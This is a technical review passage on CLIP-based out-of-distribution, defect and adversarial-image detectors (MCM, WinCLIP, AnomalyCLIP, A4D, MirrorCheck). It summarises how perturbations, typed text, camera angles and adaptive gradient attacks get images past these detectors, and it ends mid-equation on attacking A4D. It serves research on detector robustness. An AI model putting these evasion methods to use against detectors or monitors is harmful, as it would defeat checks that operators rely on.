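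Small changes to an OOD image can make it pass a CLIP-based detector. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested a detector that takes an image's highest similarity to an expected class name and subtracts its highest similarity to an unexpected one. The normal images came from CIFAR-100 and the OOD images from CIFAR-10, two sets of small pictures with different classes. Without an attack, the detector reached an AUROC of 94.7%. After Fort changed 128 OOD images by at most 1/255 per colour value, the AUROC fell below 10%, so the altered OOD images almost always scored as more normal than the real normal ones. On the same task, with the same limit on changes, detectors that used a single image classifier and no text encoder fell to between 27% and 72%, while the most robust combination of two such classifiers kept 78.6%.

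The experiment has limits besides the small number of images. The detector was given the names of the OOD classes, whereas MCM is not. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and the models need much larger inputs, so Fort enlarged the images before perturbing them. This gave the attack many more pixels to change. When he restricted the attack on one of the image-only detectors to the original 32 × 32 pixels, the detector's AUROC fell only from 98.0% to 93.1%, compared with 41.3% at the larger size. Fort doesn't report the same comparison for CLIP. However, if photographs are already at full resolution, an attacker can change that many pixels without enlarging them.

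Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, attacked MCM directly. They started from images of random noise and changed them over 500 steps to increase their similarity to the name of one listed class, while moving their embeddings away from those of the original noise. The attacker needs to know only one class name from the list. When the attacker had full access to the CLIP model, every image passed the detector, and the classifier assigned all of them to the chosen class. Images computed on two openly available CLIP models also passed a detector built on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which the attack had not used, in 69.4% of cases when the list consisted of pet breeds and 82.6% when it consisted of the ImageNet-20 classes.

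The finished images have some structure but would not pass for photographs, which matters little if no person looks at them. But someone who wants to get a particular photograph past the detector has to keep it recognisable. Inkawhich and colleagues leave attacks that start from natural images to future work, but *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes one. The attacker picks a random in-distribution image and perturbs the OOD image until the two have similar CLIP embeddings. This requires a sample of the normal images but no class names.

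Inkawhich and colleagues also reversed the attack, making models reject normal images. They changed each colour value by up to 16/255 to move the image's embedding away from its original position, which doesn't require knowing the class list. Perturbations computed on two CLIP models made other CLIP models reject 96.2% of pet photographs and 66.6% of ImageNet-100 images, compared with the 5% that the threshold rejects without an attack. Limiting the changes to 8/255 still caused many more rejections than normal. An attacker could use this to make a system discard valid inputs or raise so many false alarms that its operators ignore them.

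None of these attacks targeted NegLabel or its successors. An attacker would have to raise an image's similarity to a listed name enough to outweigh the negative labels. This requirement is stricter than MCM's, but perhaps not by much, since at a temperature of 0.01, raising one similarity by 0.05 multiplies that name's weight in the score by about 148. Methods that learn during use, such as TINS, have another possible weakness, because anyone who submits images can influence the negatives applied to later ones. Yang and colleagues designed their safeguards for difficult normal images that arrive by chance, so the safeguards may be less effective against someone who chooses images on purpose.

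The simplest attack is to write a class name on the image, which needs no computation. CLIP responds strongly to writing in an image. *Dyslexify* (2025) lists studies in which added text caused errors in zero-shot classification and object detection and got past safety filters, but it does not mention OOD detection. If "dog" is a listed class and "wolf" is not, writing "dog" across a photograph of a wolf should raise the image's similarity to "dog" and therefore its MCM score. There seems to be no published measurement of how often this works or whether negative labels prevent it.

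## Anomalies: defects in objects of a known kind

A crack in a bottle, a stain on a carpet or a bent lead on a transistor changes how an object looks but not what it is. Researchers call such a defect a sensory anomaly, and *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) uses the term for industrial defects. Miyai and colleagues note that CLIP did not change the definition of an anomaly, because what counts as normal depends on the product and not on what the model can recognise. They also point out that CLIP-based OOD detectors judge only whole images, whereas work on defects usually also aims to locate the defect.

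Most of the evidence comes from two sets of inspection photographs. MVTec AD has 1,725 test images in 15 categories, ten of objects such as bottles and screws and five of surfaces such as carpet and tile. VisA, a newer and harder set, includes circuit boards, capsules and macaroni. Both include masks that mark the defective pixels, so papers report an image-level AUROC for ranking whole images and a pixel-level AUROC for ranking individual pixels.

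### Why class names do not find a crack

A detector that compares an image with class names is unlikely to flag a crack, since a cracked bottle still matches "bottle" better than "screw" or "carpet". Adding "normal" to the class name does not help by itself. *WinCLIP* (Jeong, Zou et al., 2023) tested a score that flags an image when it poorly matches a prompt such as "normal bottle". The score's image-level AUROC on MVTec AD was 34.2%, well below chance, so defective objects usually matched the "normal" prompt better than intact ones did. Comparing each image with both "normal bottle" and "anomalous bottle" raised the AUROC to 74.0%.

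CLIP's training explains part of the difficulty. Captions mostly name the things in a picture, so the image encoder learns to recognise the main object but gets little training signal about its condition. *AA-CLIP* (2025) calls this CLIP's "Anomaly-Unawareness". In *AF-CLIP*, Fang, Lv and Su (2025) plotted where the encoder gathers information for its image embedding and found that it attends broadly to the whole image rather than focusing on the damaged part.

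Defect size is a separate problem. A vision transformer computes a vector for each patch of the image and one for the whole image, called the class token. CLIP's training compares only the class token with captions, so it doesn't force the patch vectors to match text. When Jeong and colleagues compared patch vectors with descriptions of normal and damaged objects, the pixel-level AUROC was 22.4%. Fang and colleagues got 20.0% in a similar test with a larger CLIP model. Figures so far below 50% mean that the maps are systematically reversed, with intact areas scoring as more damaged than the defects. Flipping Jeong and colleagues' maps would raise the AUROC to 77.6%, but knowing to flip them would require labelled defects.

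### WinCLIP step by step

WinCLIP works around both problems without training anything. Jeong and colleagues first wrote seven descriptions of the normal state, including "flawless [object]" and "[object] without defect", and four of the abnormal state, such as "damaged [object]" and "[object] with flaw". They put each into 22 templates, among them "a close-up photo of a ..." and "a photo of a ... for visual inspection", which gave 154 normal and 88 abnormal texts for each kind of object. WinCLIP averages the embeddings within each group to get one normal and one abnormal vector.

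If $s_n$ and $s_d$ are an image's similarities to these two vectors, its anomaly score is the softmax share of the damaged one:

$$A(x)=\frac{e^{s_d/\tau}}{e^{s_d/\tau}+e^{s_n/\tau}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_d-s_n)/\tau}}$$

The score depends only on the difference $s_d-s_n$, so anything that raises both similarities equally, such as a clear view of the bottle, leaves it unchanged. At a temperature of 0.01, an image whose similarity to "normal" is 0.27 scores 0.27 if its similarity to "damaged" is 0.26, and 0.73 if that similarity is 0.28. If all vectors have length 1, the difference equals $u\cdot(t_d-t_n)$, where $u$ is the image embedding and $t_d$ and $t_n$ are the two text vectors. WinCLIP is therefore a linear classifier on frozen features whose weights come from words instead of labelled images.

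Most of its gain in accuracy comes from the choice of words. Replacing "normal" and "anomalous" with the lists of states raised the image-level AUROC on MVTec AD from 74.0% to 89.8%. People who write captions probably use "damaged" far more often than "anomalous". The templates added one point, and scoring several crops of each image added another, for a final 91.8%. With the standard CLIP templates designed for ImageNet, the simple version reached only 74.1%.

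To find where the defect is, WinCLIP slides a small window across the image. The default encoder divides a 240 × 240 image into a grid of 15 × 15 patches, and each window covers 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 patches. WinCLIP passes only the patches inside the window through the encoder and uses the resulting class token to represent that region. CLIP learned to match class tokens with text, so the same two text vectors can score each region. Cutting out each region, enlarging it and encoding it as a separate picture took nearly four times as long per image as WinCLIP's method (1,442 against 389 milliseconds) and gave a lower pixel-level AUROC (77.9% against 85.1%).

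Each pixel lies in several overlapping windows. WinCLIP combines their scores $a_1,\dots,a_m$ with a harmonic mean,

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{a_k}\right)^{-1},$$

which low values dominate. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18, so a pixel scores high only if nearly every window that contains it looks damaged. Without this step the pixel-level AUROC falls to 81.5%. Finally, WinCLIP combines the maps for the two window sizes with the score of the whole image, again harmonically.

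In the version without reference images, the windows affect only the map. The method classifies the whole picture from whole-image embeddings, which limits how small a defect it can detect. MVTec AD photographs are 700 to 1,024 pixels wide, and at 240 pixels a scratch four pixels across shrinks to about one. Jeong and colleagues list tiny defects among the main failures, along with harmless irregularities, such as holes that belong in a circuit board, and defects that are apparent only by comparison with a correct specimen, such as a missing capacitor or an upside-down metal nut.

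For such cases they built WinCLIP+, which also stores the patch and window embeddings of a few normal images. It scores each region of a new image by the distance from its embedding to the nearest stored one, then averages the highest of these scores with the text-based score. One normal image raises the image-level AUROC on MVTec AD to 93.1%, and four raise it to 95.2%.

### Learning "damaged" from other products

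Writing good descriptions takes effort and some knowledge of the product. On one VisA circuit board, WinCLIP scored 51.2%, about chance, and adding descriptions of that board's own defects raised the score only to 56.5%. *AnomalyCLIP* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2024) therefore learns the descriptions from data. It uses two prompts, one for normality in general and one for abnormality in general, which contain learned vectors instead of hand-written states and do not name the product. The idea is that a scratch on a capsule has something in common with a scratch on a floor tile.

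Training adjusts these vectors, plus others inserted in the layers of the text encoder, so that the prompts separate normal from defective images and, within an image, normal from defective patches. CLIP's image encoder keeps its weights, but Zhou and colleagues change its attention, the mechanism that passes information between patches. Ordinarily a patch can receive information from any relevant part of the image, but in AnomalyCLIP it mainly uses its own information and that of patches with similar content, which keeps more local detail. Fang and colleagues object that a long scratch crosses many patches, so a model that relies mostly on nearby patches may miss evidence further along the scratch. They also found that the modified attention still spreads widely in the deeper layers.

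AF-CLIP adds a small trainable attention layer, called an adapter, to the output of CLIP's image encoder. During training, the adapter learns to draw information from damaged areas into the class token and the patch vectors. Before the adapter is applied, AF-CLIP blends each patch vector with its neighbours over areas of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 patches so that it can respond to defects of different sizes. Each prompt has a learned beginning and a fixed ending, "without defect" or "with defect". An extra loss term penalises the model when normal and damaged patches resemble each other more than patches of the same kind do.

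Fang and colleagues added these parts one at a time. On MVTec AD, fixed prompts on unmodified CLIP gave an AUROC of 87.7% at image level and 20.0% at pixel level. Learned prompts alone lowered the image-level figure to 67.6% but raised the pixel-level figure to 79.6%. Adding the adapter brought the two figures to 88.7% and 90.2%, and the complete method reached 92.9% and 92.3%. In this design, at least, better descriptions of damage were of limited use until the image features also responded to damage.

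Other recent methods also adapt both encoders. AA-CLIP first trains the text encoder to separate normal from abnormal descriptions, then aligns the patch features with the resulting text features. *MFP-CLIP* (Yuan, Jie and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the image by a rough initial anomaly map and feeds the product back into the image encoder, so that a second pass focuses on the suspicious areas.

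All of these papers describe their methods as zero-shot, but in most of them the term means only that training used no images of the products in the test. Yuan and colleagues explain that the model trains on an auxiliary dataset of normal and defective images, with masks, that does not overlap with the test set. They name WinCLIP as the exception that needs no training. In the comparison below, by Fang and colleagues, every trained method learned from labelled VisA defects before its test on MVTec AD, and vice versa. VAND adds trained linear layers to CLIP's image features, and AdaCLIP trains prompts in both encoders.

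| Method | Labelled defects of other products? | MVTec AD, image-level | VisA, image-level | MVTec AD, pixel-level | VisA, pixel-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP | No | 91.8% | 78.1% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| VAND | Yes | 86.1% | 78.0% | 87.6% | 94.2% |
| AnomalyCLIP | Yes | 91.5% | 82.1% | 91.1% | 95.5% |
| AdaCLIP | Yes | 92.1% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 95.8% |
| AA-CLIP | Yes | 90.5% | 84.6% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
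| AF-CLIP | Yes | 92.9% | 88.5% | 92.3% | 96.2% |

On MVTec AD, training on thousands of labelled pixels barely improves image-level detection. AF-CLIP scores only 1.1 points higher than a 2023 method that was trained on no defects. On VisA, the gain is over ten points. Training also consistently improves defect localization.

Pixel-level AUROC makes the anomaly maps look better than they are. Because nearly all pixels are normal, a map can rank most pairs of normal and defective pixels correctly and still mark far too large an area. Jeong and colleagues make this point about their own method, WinCLIP. With four normal images, WinCLIP+ has a pixel-level AUROC of 96.2% on MVTec AD, but its best F1 score, which penalizes both missed defect pixels and normal pixels marked as defective, is 59.5%. Without normal images, WinCLIP's best F1 scores are 31.7% on MVTec AD and 14.8% on VisA.

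A factory with plenty of normal images has better options than CLIP. PatchCore, which compares image patches with a large store of normal ones and uses no text, reached 99.6% at image level with the full MVTec AD training set. *A Survey on Foundation-Model-Based Industrial Defect Detection* (Yang, Chang et al., 2025) likewise reports around 99% for detectors trained for the task, and finds them faster than those built on large pre-trained models. CLIP is most useful for a new product with few or no images.

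### Which defects it misses, and what carries over to medicine

The averages hide large differences between kinds of defect. Kakda, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026) broke down AnomalyCLIP's results on MVTec AD in *Analyzing VLM-Based Approaches for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation*. Its AUROC was 98.3% for structural breaks, 80.1% for logical errors, where every part may look fine but the arrangement is wrong, and 75.7% for missing components. A part that is cleanly absent leaves few of the general signs of damage that such a detector looks for. Defects with high visual contrast scored 93.9% and those with low contrast 76.8%. Some of these groups contain only three types of defect, so the exact figures matter less than the order.

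Fang and colleagues also tested whether models trained on the industrial defects in MVTec AD can find abnormalities in medical images.

| Medical dataset | Task | WinCLIP | AnomalyCLIP | AF-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainMRI | Flag abnormal brain scans | 96.6% | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Br35H | Flag abnormal brain scans | 80.5% | 94.6% | 96.7% |
| ISIC | Locate skin lesions | 93.3% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
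| CVC-ClinicDB | Locate polyps | 51.2% | 82.9% | 87.1% |
| CVC-ColonDB | Locate polyps | 70.3% | 81.9% | 83.2% |
| Kvasir | Locate polyps | 69.7% | 78.9% | 84.5% |

Surprisingly, training on industrial defects such as scratched metal can help a model detect polyps, and both trained methods clearly beat WinCLIP on four of the six datasets. Industrial training can also hurt, since on BrainMRI WinCLIP has a higher AUROC than all five trained methods in the comparison, and AdaCLIP falls to 80.6%. These figures also do not show how many tumours a detector would miss at a threshold that a hospital could use.

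### Two incompatible results for WinCLIP

Kakda and colleagues also ran WinCLIP on MVTec AD and report an image-level AUROC of 61.2%, far below the 91.8% that Jeong and colleagues originally reported. They report 91.6% for AnomalyCLIP and conclude that it substantially outperforms WinCLIP.

The test data and the metric are unlikely to be the cause. Kakda and colleagues ran AnomalyCLIP with its official code and trained weights, and their 91.6% agrees with the 91.5% that Fang and colleagues list. The problem therefore seems to be in how Kakda and colleagues ran WinCLIP. They do not state whose code they used or which CLIP model. The choice of model affects the score, but not enough to explain their result, since the worst of the seven CLIP versions that Jeong and colleagues tried still reached 79.2%.

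Kakda and colleagues' scores are lower than the original WinCLIP's in all 15 categories, and on tile they report 14.9% against the original's 100.0%. A detector that could not tell broken tiles from intact ones would score about 50%, so a score of 14.9% means that theirs does distinguish them but usually ranks them the wrong way round. Kakda and colleagues blame template prompts that suit subtle textures badly, but the original WinCLIP also uses template prompts. Tile alone cannot explain the gap either, since a perfect score there would raise their average only to about 67%.

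Their description of the score differs from the original in a way that could cause such a reversal. The original compares a window's similarity to the normal prompts with its similarity to the damage prompts. In their formula, a window's score is its highest similarity to any prompt, whether the prompt describes a normal or a damaged object. An intact tile with a similarity of 0.30 to "flawless tile" would then score as more anomalous than a broken one with a similarity of 0.27 to "damaged tile". If the code follows this formula, the score measures how recognisable the object is, and damage would often lower it. But the formula may only loosely summarise code that does something else, so the cause is not established.

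Independent evidence favours the higher figure for WinCLIP, 91.8%. In Fang and colleagues' own baseline, unmodified CLIP with one text for "without defect" and one for "with defect" reached 87.7% on MVTec AD. WinCLIP is based on the same comparison with many more texts, so it would be odd if it scored 26 points lower. Their table also lists 91.8% for WinCLIP, but that number matches the original to the decimal and was probably copied from it, so it isn't independent confirmation. The 61.2% is best treated as a failed reproduction, and it does not show that AnomalyCLIP is 30 points better.

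### When someone wants to hide a defect

The photographs in MVTec AD and VisA show defects under steady conditions, and nobody tried to conceal them. High scores on these datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would detect defects in photographs submitted by a supplier that wants its defective parts to pass inspection.

Such a supplier might not need to edit the images digitally. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) rotated test images and shifted their hue and saturation, within limits that left the defects plain to a human eye. With the worst setting for each image, performance in locating defects dropped by up to 40%. The researchers meant to simulate natural variation, but an adversary would also pick the worst case for each image, and anyone who holds the camera can choose the angle and the lighting.

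Anomaly detectors output a score rather than a class label, so attacks with small computed perturbations target that score. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the usual method. The attacker follows the gradient of the anomaly score over many small steps, lowering the score of a defective image or raising that of a normal one, while staying within the perturbation budget. A successful attack can push AUROC below 50% by raising the scores of normal images above those of defective ones.

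Khan and Krawczyk ran this attack on a detector that resembles the reference-image half of WinCLIP+. It stores patch features from four normal images and scores a new patch by its distance to the nearest stored one. The features come from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, which they chose partly to exclude the effect of prompts. Gradients through a nearest-neighbour search are erratic because the nearest neighbour changes as the image does, so they trained a small network to predict the distance and attacked that network instead. With changes of at most 8/255, the ranking on MVTec AD reversed, so that intact objects scored as more anomalous than defective ones.

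They then built a defence from two parts. The first scores several copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels so that the perturbation no longer lines up with the encoder's patches, and takes the median score. The second is a small network trained to move perturbed features back towards clean ones. Across MVTec AD, VisA and a third industrial set, MPDD, the defence raises the image-level AUROC under attack by about 27% and lowers it on unaltered images by about three points or less. Khan and Krawczyk also say it holds under an adaptive attack. But a reversed ranking means an AUROC below 50%, so a gain of that size on MVTec AD would leave the defended detector below about 77%, too low to rely on for security.

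The test is harsher than the supplier's situation in that it also raises the scores of normal images. This helps a saboteur who wants false alarms, but someone hiding a defect doesn't need it. The attacker also has to change the image file after the photograph is taken, with full access to the encoder and knowledge of where the defect is. An attacker has little opportunity to do this if the camera sends pictures straight from the production line to the detector.

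There seems to be no published attack of this kind on WinCLIP, AnomalyCLIP or AF-CLIP, but their design gives little reason to expect them to resist one better. WinCLIP's image-level score is a smooth function of the image, so an attacker can follow its gradient directly, without a substitute network. The prompts and the encoder weights are public. The attack only has to move one embedding a short way from "damaged" towards "normal", and attacks on CLIP-based OOD detectors have already moved embeddings much further.

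The harmonic mean may even help an attacker keep a defect off the anomaly map, because it gives low scores more weight. Suppose nine windows cover a damaged pixel and each scores 0.9. If a perturbation lowers just one of them to 0.05, the pixel's combined score at that window size falls from 0.9 to 0.31, whereas an ordinary average would fall only to 0.81. Jeong and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to suppress false alarms on normal pixels, and it improves accuracy when there is no attack.

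## Adversarial examples: using CLIP to detect attacks on other models

An OOD detector should accept an adversarial example of a listed object, because the picture still shows that object and only the classifier's answer is wrong. Detecting the attack instead requires finding signs of tampering in the pixels or a mismatch between the picture and the answer from the victim (the model under attack).

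*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents A4D, which detects attacks by using CLIP to compare an image with ten descriptions of noise and tampering. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) generates an image from the victim model's answer and uses CLIP to compare it with the original.

### Why a second model might help

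Using CLIP as an independent detector requires three assumptions. The first is that the attacker computed the perturbation on some other model, so CLIP's embedding still reflects what the picture shows. The second is that the attack still leaves a trace CLIP can detect. The third is that the attacker is not also trying to fool CLIP. If all three hold, one detector can protect any image model without access to its weights or advance knowledge of the attack.

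The less a perturbation affects CLIP, the less there is to detect in its embedding. A4D needs the perturbation to move the embedding, but MirrorCheck uses the embedding as evidence of what the attacked image really shows, so it needs the embedding to stay roughly in place.

Krakover and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings of small photographs before and after attacks on image classifiers. As the perturbation budget grew, the average embedding of the attacked images moved steadily further from the clean average. The embeddings also moved in a common direction. A crude detector that measured how close an image's embedding was to the end of that path reached an AUROC of 93.9% on the simplest attack, but only 66% to 67% on two subtler ones.

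*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for attacks on CLIP and similar models. CLIP's embeddings of ordinary images occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions. An attack tends to push an embedding out of the region where clean images lie, which increases its expected distance from a randomly chosen clean embedding. The paper's detector measures such distances and uses no text.

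### A4D: ten descriptions of a tampered image

Each of A4D's ten texts begins with "An image" and continues with a phrase such as "with noise", "with unnatural texture", "with adversarial perturbations" or "that contains tampering". The developer computes the text embeddings once, takes 200 clean images from the relevant dataset, and records every image's similarity to every text. A4D then standardises the similarity $s_j(x)$ between a new image $x$ and text $j$ by subtracting the clean images' average similarity to that text, $m_j$, and dividing by their standard deviation, $\sigma_j$. If clean images average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.01, an image with a similarity of 0.22 gets a standardised value of 2.

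The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the ten values:

$$A(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{10}v_j\,\frac{s_j(x)-m_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The weights $v_j$ are the first principal component of the clean values, the direction along which clean images differ most. Attacks may not push images in that direction, and a principal component has no inherent sign, so the developer also has to decide which end indicates an attack. In practice the weights matter little. Krakover and colleagues report an average AUROC of 92.5% with them and 91.0% with a simple average over the texts, so most of the detector's accuracy comes from the wording of the texts.

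A4D's developers believe it is the first method to use CLIP to detect adversarial images, but *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) had already adapted CLIP to do this for images of faces, with a trained adapter and learned prompts. A4D trains no network and takes about 9 milliseconds per image.

Krakover and colleagues tested it on seven attacks against four classifiers. FGSM takes one step along the gradient of the classifier's error, while BIM and PGD take many small steps. AutoAttack combines several attacks, and Square needs only the classifier's outputs. All five had a perturbation budget of 8/255. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool have no fixed budget and search for a small change just large enough to change the classifier's output. The last column shows results for a much simpler detector, which uses wavelets to estimate the noise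 in an image.

| Attack | A4D, Wide-ResNet | A4D, ResNet34 | A4D, DeiT-Small | A4D, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Wavelet noise estimate, Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.64% | 94.70% | 99.24% | 93.80% | 99.64% |
| PGD | 99.67% | 98.01% | 98.16% | 95.38% | 97.43% |
| AutoAttack | 99.75% | 96.79% | 98.39% | 97.87% | 97.68% |
| BIM | 99.44% | 96.27% | 97.76% | 83.18% | 82.88% |
| Square | 93.61% | 95.57% | 97.84% | 98.24% | 70.28% |
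| Carlini-Wagner | 78.03% | 86.27% | 77.31% | 62.83% | 50.48% |
| DeepFool | 77.55% | 85.64% | 78.62% | 63.47% | 50.11% |

On Wide-ResNet, A4D distinguishes PGD images from clean ones with an AUROC of 99.67%, but its AUROC for Carlini-Wagner images is only 78.03%. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of clean images would catch about 99% of PGD attacks but only about 29% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. An attacker using Carlini-Wagner would then get most images past the detector, even without knowing about A4D.

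Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the perturbations. They measured how well the edges in each perturbation match those in the original image. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool mostly change pixels along existing edges, whereas the other attacks add something closer to random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on seven attacks and doesn't account for the size of the perturbations. The two attacks that A4D detects poorly are also the two that try to keep the change small, and Krakover and colleagues' own measurements show that smaller perturbations move CLIP's embedding less. Comparing noise-like and edge-like perturbations of equal size would help separate the two causes.

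The wavelet column shows how much CLIP contributes. On FGSM the simple noise estimate matches A4D, and on ResNet34 it does better (99.58% against 94.70%). CLIP helps most with BIM, Square and the two subtle attacks, on which the noise estimate is no better than chance. *FeatureLens* (2025) also reports good detection of FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner images without CLIP, using a small classifier on 51 measurements of frequency, gradients, edges and texture. Much of the trace of an attack therefore seems to lie in the image's fine texture. It is unclear how A4D would treat a grainy night photograph or a heavily compressed one, which also fit "An image with noise". Krakover and colleagues say the clean images must represent those the detector will be used on, and leave other cases to future work.

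### What "zero-shot" covers in A4D

No part of A4D is trained on attacked images, but Krakover and colleagues used such images to make two design choices. They picked the ten texts by hand according to how well each performed on a validation set. The wording matters a great deal, since "An image with noise" separates clean from attacked images while "A noisy image" is nearly useless. They also chose how to combine the texts using a validation set that contained images from the same seven attacks. A user with only clean images could not have made either choice this way.

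The DeiT-Small results are not independent of this tuning and are best read as validation results. The comparison of ways to combine the texts used validation images attacked through DeiT-Small, and the chosen method scored 99.24%, 98.16%, 98.39%, 97.76%, 77.31%, 78.62% and 97.84%. The DeiT-Small figures in the main results are the same to two decimals for all seven attacks, and two separate samples would be very unlikely to match this closely.

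The results on the other three classifiers are a fairer test. A4D's average is as high on Wide-ResNet (92.5%) and ResNet34 (93.3%) as on DeiT-Small, which suggests that the texts do not depend on one classifier. It drops to 85.0% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where an older method that uses the classifier's internal features and is tuned for each attack averages 88.9%. But every classifier was tested with the same seven attacks, all of which influenced the choice of texts, so A4D was not tested on a new kind of attack.

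### MirrorCheck: regenerating the picture from the caption

MirrorCheck examines the victim model's output rather than the texture of the perturbation. Fares and colleagues designed it mainly for models that describe images in words. If an attack makes such a model describe a photograph of a dog as "a plate of pasta", a picture generated from that caption will look nothing like the photograph.

The detector passes the victim's caption to a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion. It then computes the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the original and generated images, and flags the original if the similarity is below a threshold. For a plain image classifier, the class name replaces the caption. In both cases, the defender needs only the victim's output, not access to its internals.

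A more obvious test would skip the generated picture and compare the caption with the original image. Fares and colleagues tried this as a baseline and got detection rates of only 0.51 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. They argue that models like CLIP treat a caption much like a bag of words and handle positions and verbs badly. That doesn't fully explain the result, because many of the attacks targeted a randomly chosen caption of a different photograph, and telling "dog" from "pasta" doesn't require understanding word order. The baseline might have used a CLIP model that the attack also fooled, or a poorly chosen threshold. Until someone else repeats the comparison, the low figures are weak evidence against direct image-caption checks in general.

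The table shows six of the twelve combinations of victim model and attack that Fares and colleagues report. The last column gives results for the randomised version of MirrorCheck, which randomly picks a new text-to-image model and a new set of encoders for each image and adds slight random noise to the encoders' weights.

| Victim | Attack | CLIP, image against caption | Best other method | MirrorCheck |
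|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, queries | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| BLIP-2 | Attack-Bard | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| OpenFlamingo | Attack-MMFM | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

MirrorCheck does very well on some captioning models, but other methods match or beat it in the last four rows. On MiniGPT-4, the similarity between the original and generated images averages only about 0.06 to 0.09 lower for attacked images than for clean ones. One possible reason is that the attack often failed to change MiniGPT-4's output, leaving no wrong answer for MirrorCheck to detect.

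Attacks on image classifiers show how MirrorCheck differs from A4D. Using five encoders to detect attacks on DenseNet, MirrorCheck has an accuracy of about 0.85 on PGD, 0.84 on DeepFool and 0.83 on Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are subtler than PGD but hardly any harder to detect, because a wrong class name produces a wrong picture however the attacker caused the error. For the same reason, MirrorCheck cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake by the victim model, and it will be less reliable when the wrong class looks like the right one, as with two similar dog breeds.

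False alarms are common. In tests on four captioning models against the transfer version of AttackVLM, a version of MirrorCheck with five fixed CLIP encoders flagged between 10% and 17% of clean images. For UniDiffuser, it caught 87% of the attacks and flagged 13% of the clean images. At those rates, if one image in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 150 flagged images would be an attack.

The process is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per image: 0.2 for the caption, 5 to generate the picture and 10 for the comparison. Fares and colleagues say that cutting the generator's steps from 50 to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds with little loss of accuracy. Fewer steps alone cannot explain that saving, since the comparison takes 10 seconds.

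### When the attack was computed on CLIP

It is reasonable to assume that an attack on an image classifier was computed on a model other than CLIP, but that assumption is often unreasonable for attacks on chatbots and captioning models. An attacker who cannot get the victim's weights often relies on a transfer attack, which computes the adversarial images on another model. AttackVLM, one of the first transfer attacks on chatbots and captioning models, used models such as CLIP and BLIP for this step, according to *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026). CLIP, which is supposed to provide an independent check, may therefore be the model that the attacker set out to fool.

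MirrorCheck's results include a probable case of a detector failing because it shared an encoder with the attacker. When Fares and colleagues used only CLIP ViT-B/32 to compare each input image with the picture generated from its caption, accuracy on the transfer version of AttackVLM against UniDiffuser was 0.366, worse than guessing. Attacked images matched their generated pictures better than clean images did, with an average similarity of 0.807 compared with 0.750. The other four CLIP encoders reached accuracies of 0.87 to 0.92 on the same images. The attack had probably already moved the ViT-B/32 embedding towards the false caption, so the picture generated from that caption matched it well. However, accuracy with ViT-B/32 rose to 0.895 when ControlNet generated the pictures, which this explanation does not predict. Fares and colleagues use several encoders because they anticipated the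 risk of sharing one with the attacker.

A detector that looks for signs of tampering can use the same CLIP model that the attack was computed on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* describes such a detector. It compares an image with 70 general texts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the similarities in 43 numbers. Some of these measure how much the similarities change when the detector slightly shifts, blurs or recolours the image. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns the numbers into a score. The detector's AUROC ranges from 91.0% to 99.95% across three datasets, three CLIP-style models and five attacks. When PGD was the only attack used in training, the AUROC was still at least 90% on the other four.

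On Carlini-Wagner images, this detector reaches 99.6% in its test on small photographs with CLIP ViT-B/16, while A4D reached 78.0% on Wide-ResNet. Training on attacked images explains part of the difference. The model under attack probably matters too, because an attack on CLIP has to move CLIP's embedding, whereas an attack on Wide-ResNet changes that embedding only as a side effect. A CLIP-based detector may therefore be weaker when the attack targets another model. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) calls CLIP itself highly vulnerable to perturbed images, and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) is among the works that try to defend it while it is in use.

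### When the attacker knows about the detector

None of Krakover and colleagues' attacks took A4D into account, and its formula suggests that an informed attacker would have an easy time. If all embeddings have length 1, the score reduces to

$$A(x)=w\cdot u-c,\qquad w=\sum_{j}\frac{v_j}{\sigma_j}\,t_j,\qquad c=\sum_j\frac{v_jm_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $u$ is the image embedding and $t_j$ the embedding of text $j$. A4D is a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features, with weights that come from ten published texts and 200 clean images. An attacker with access to the same encoder can choose the altered image $x'$ to maximise

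$$L(x')-\beta A(x'),$$

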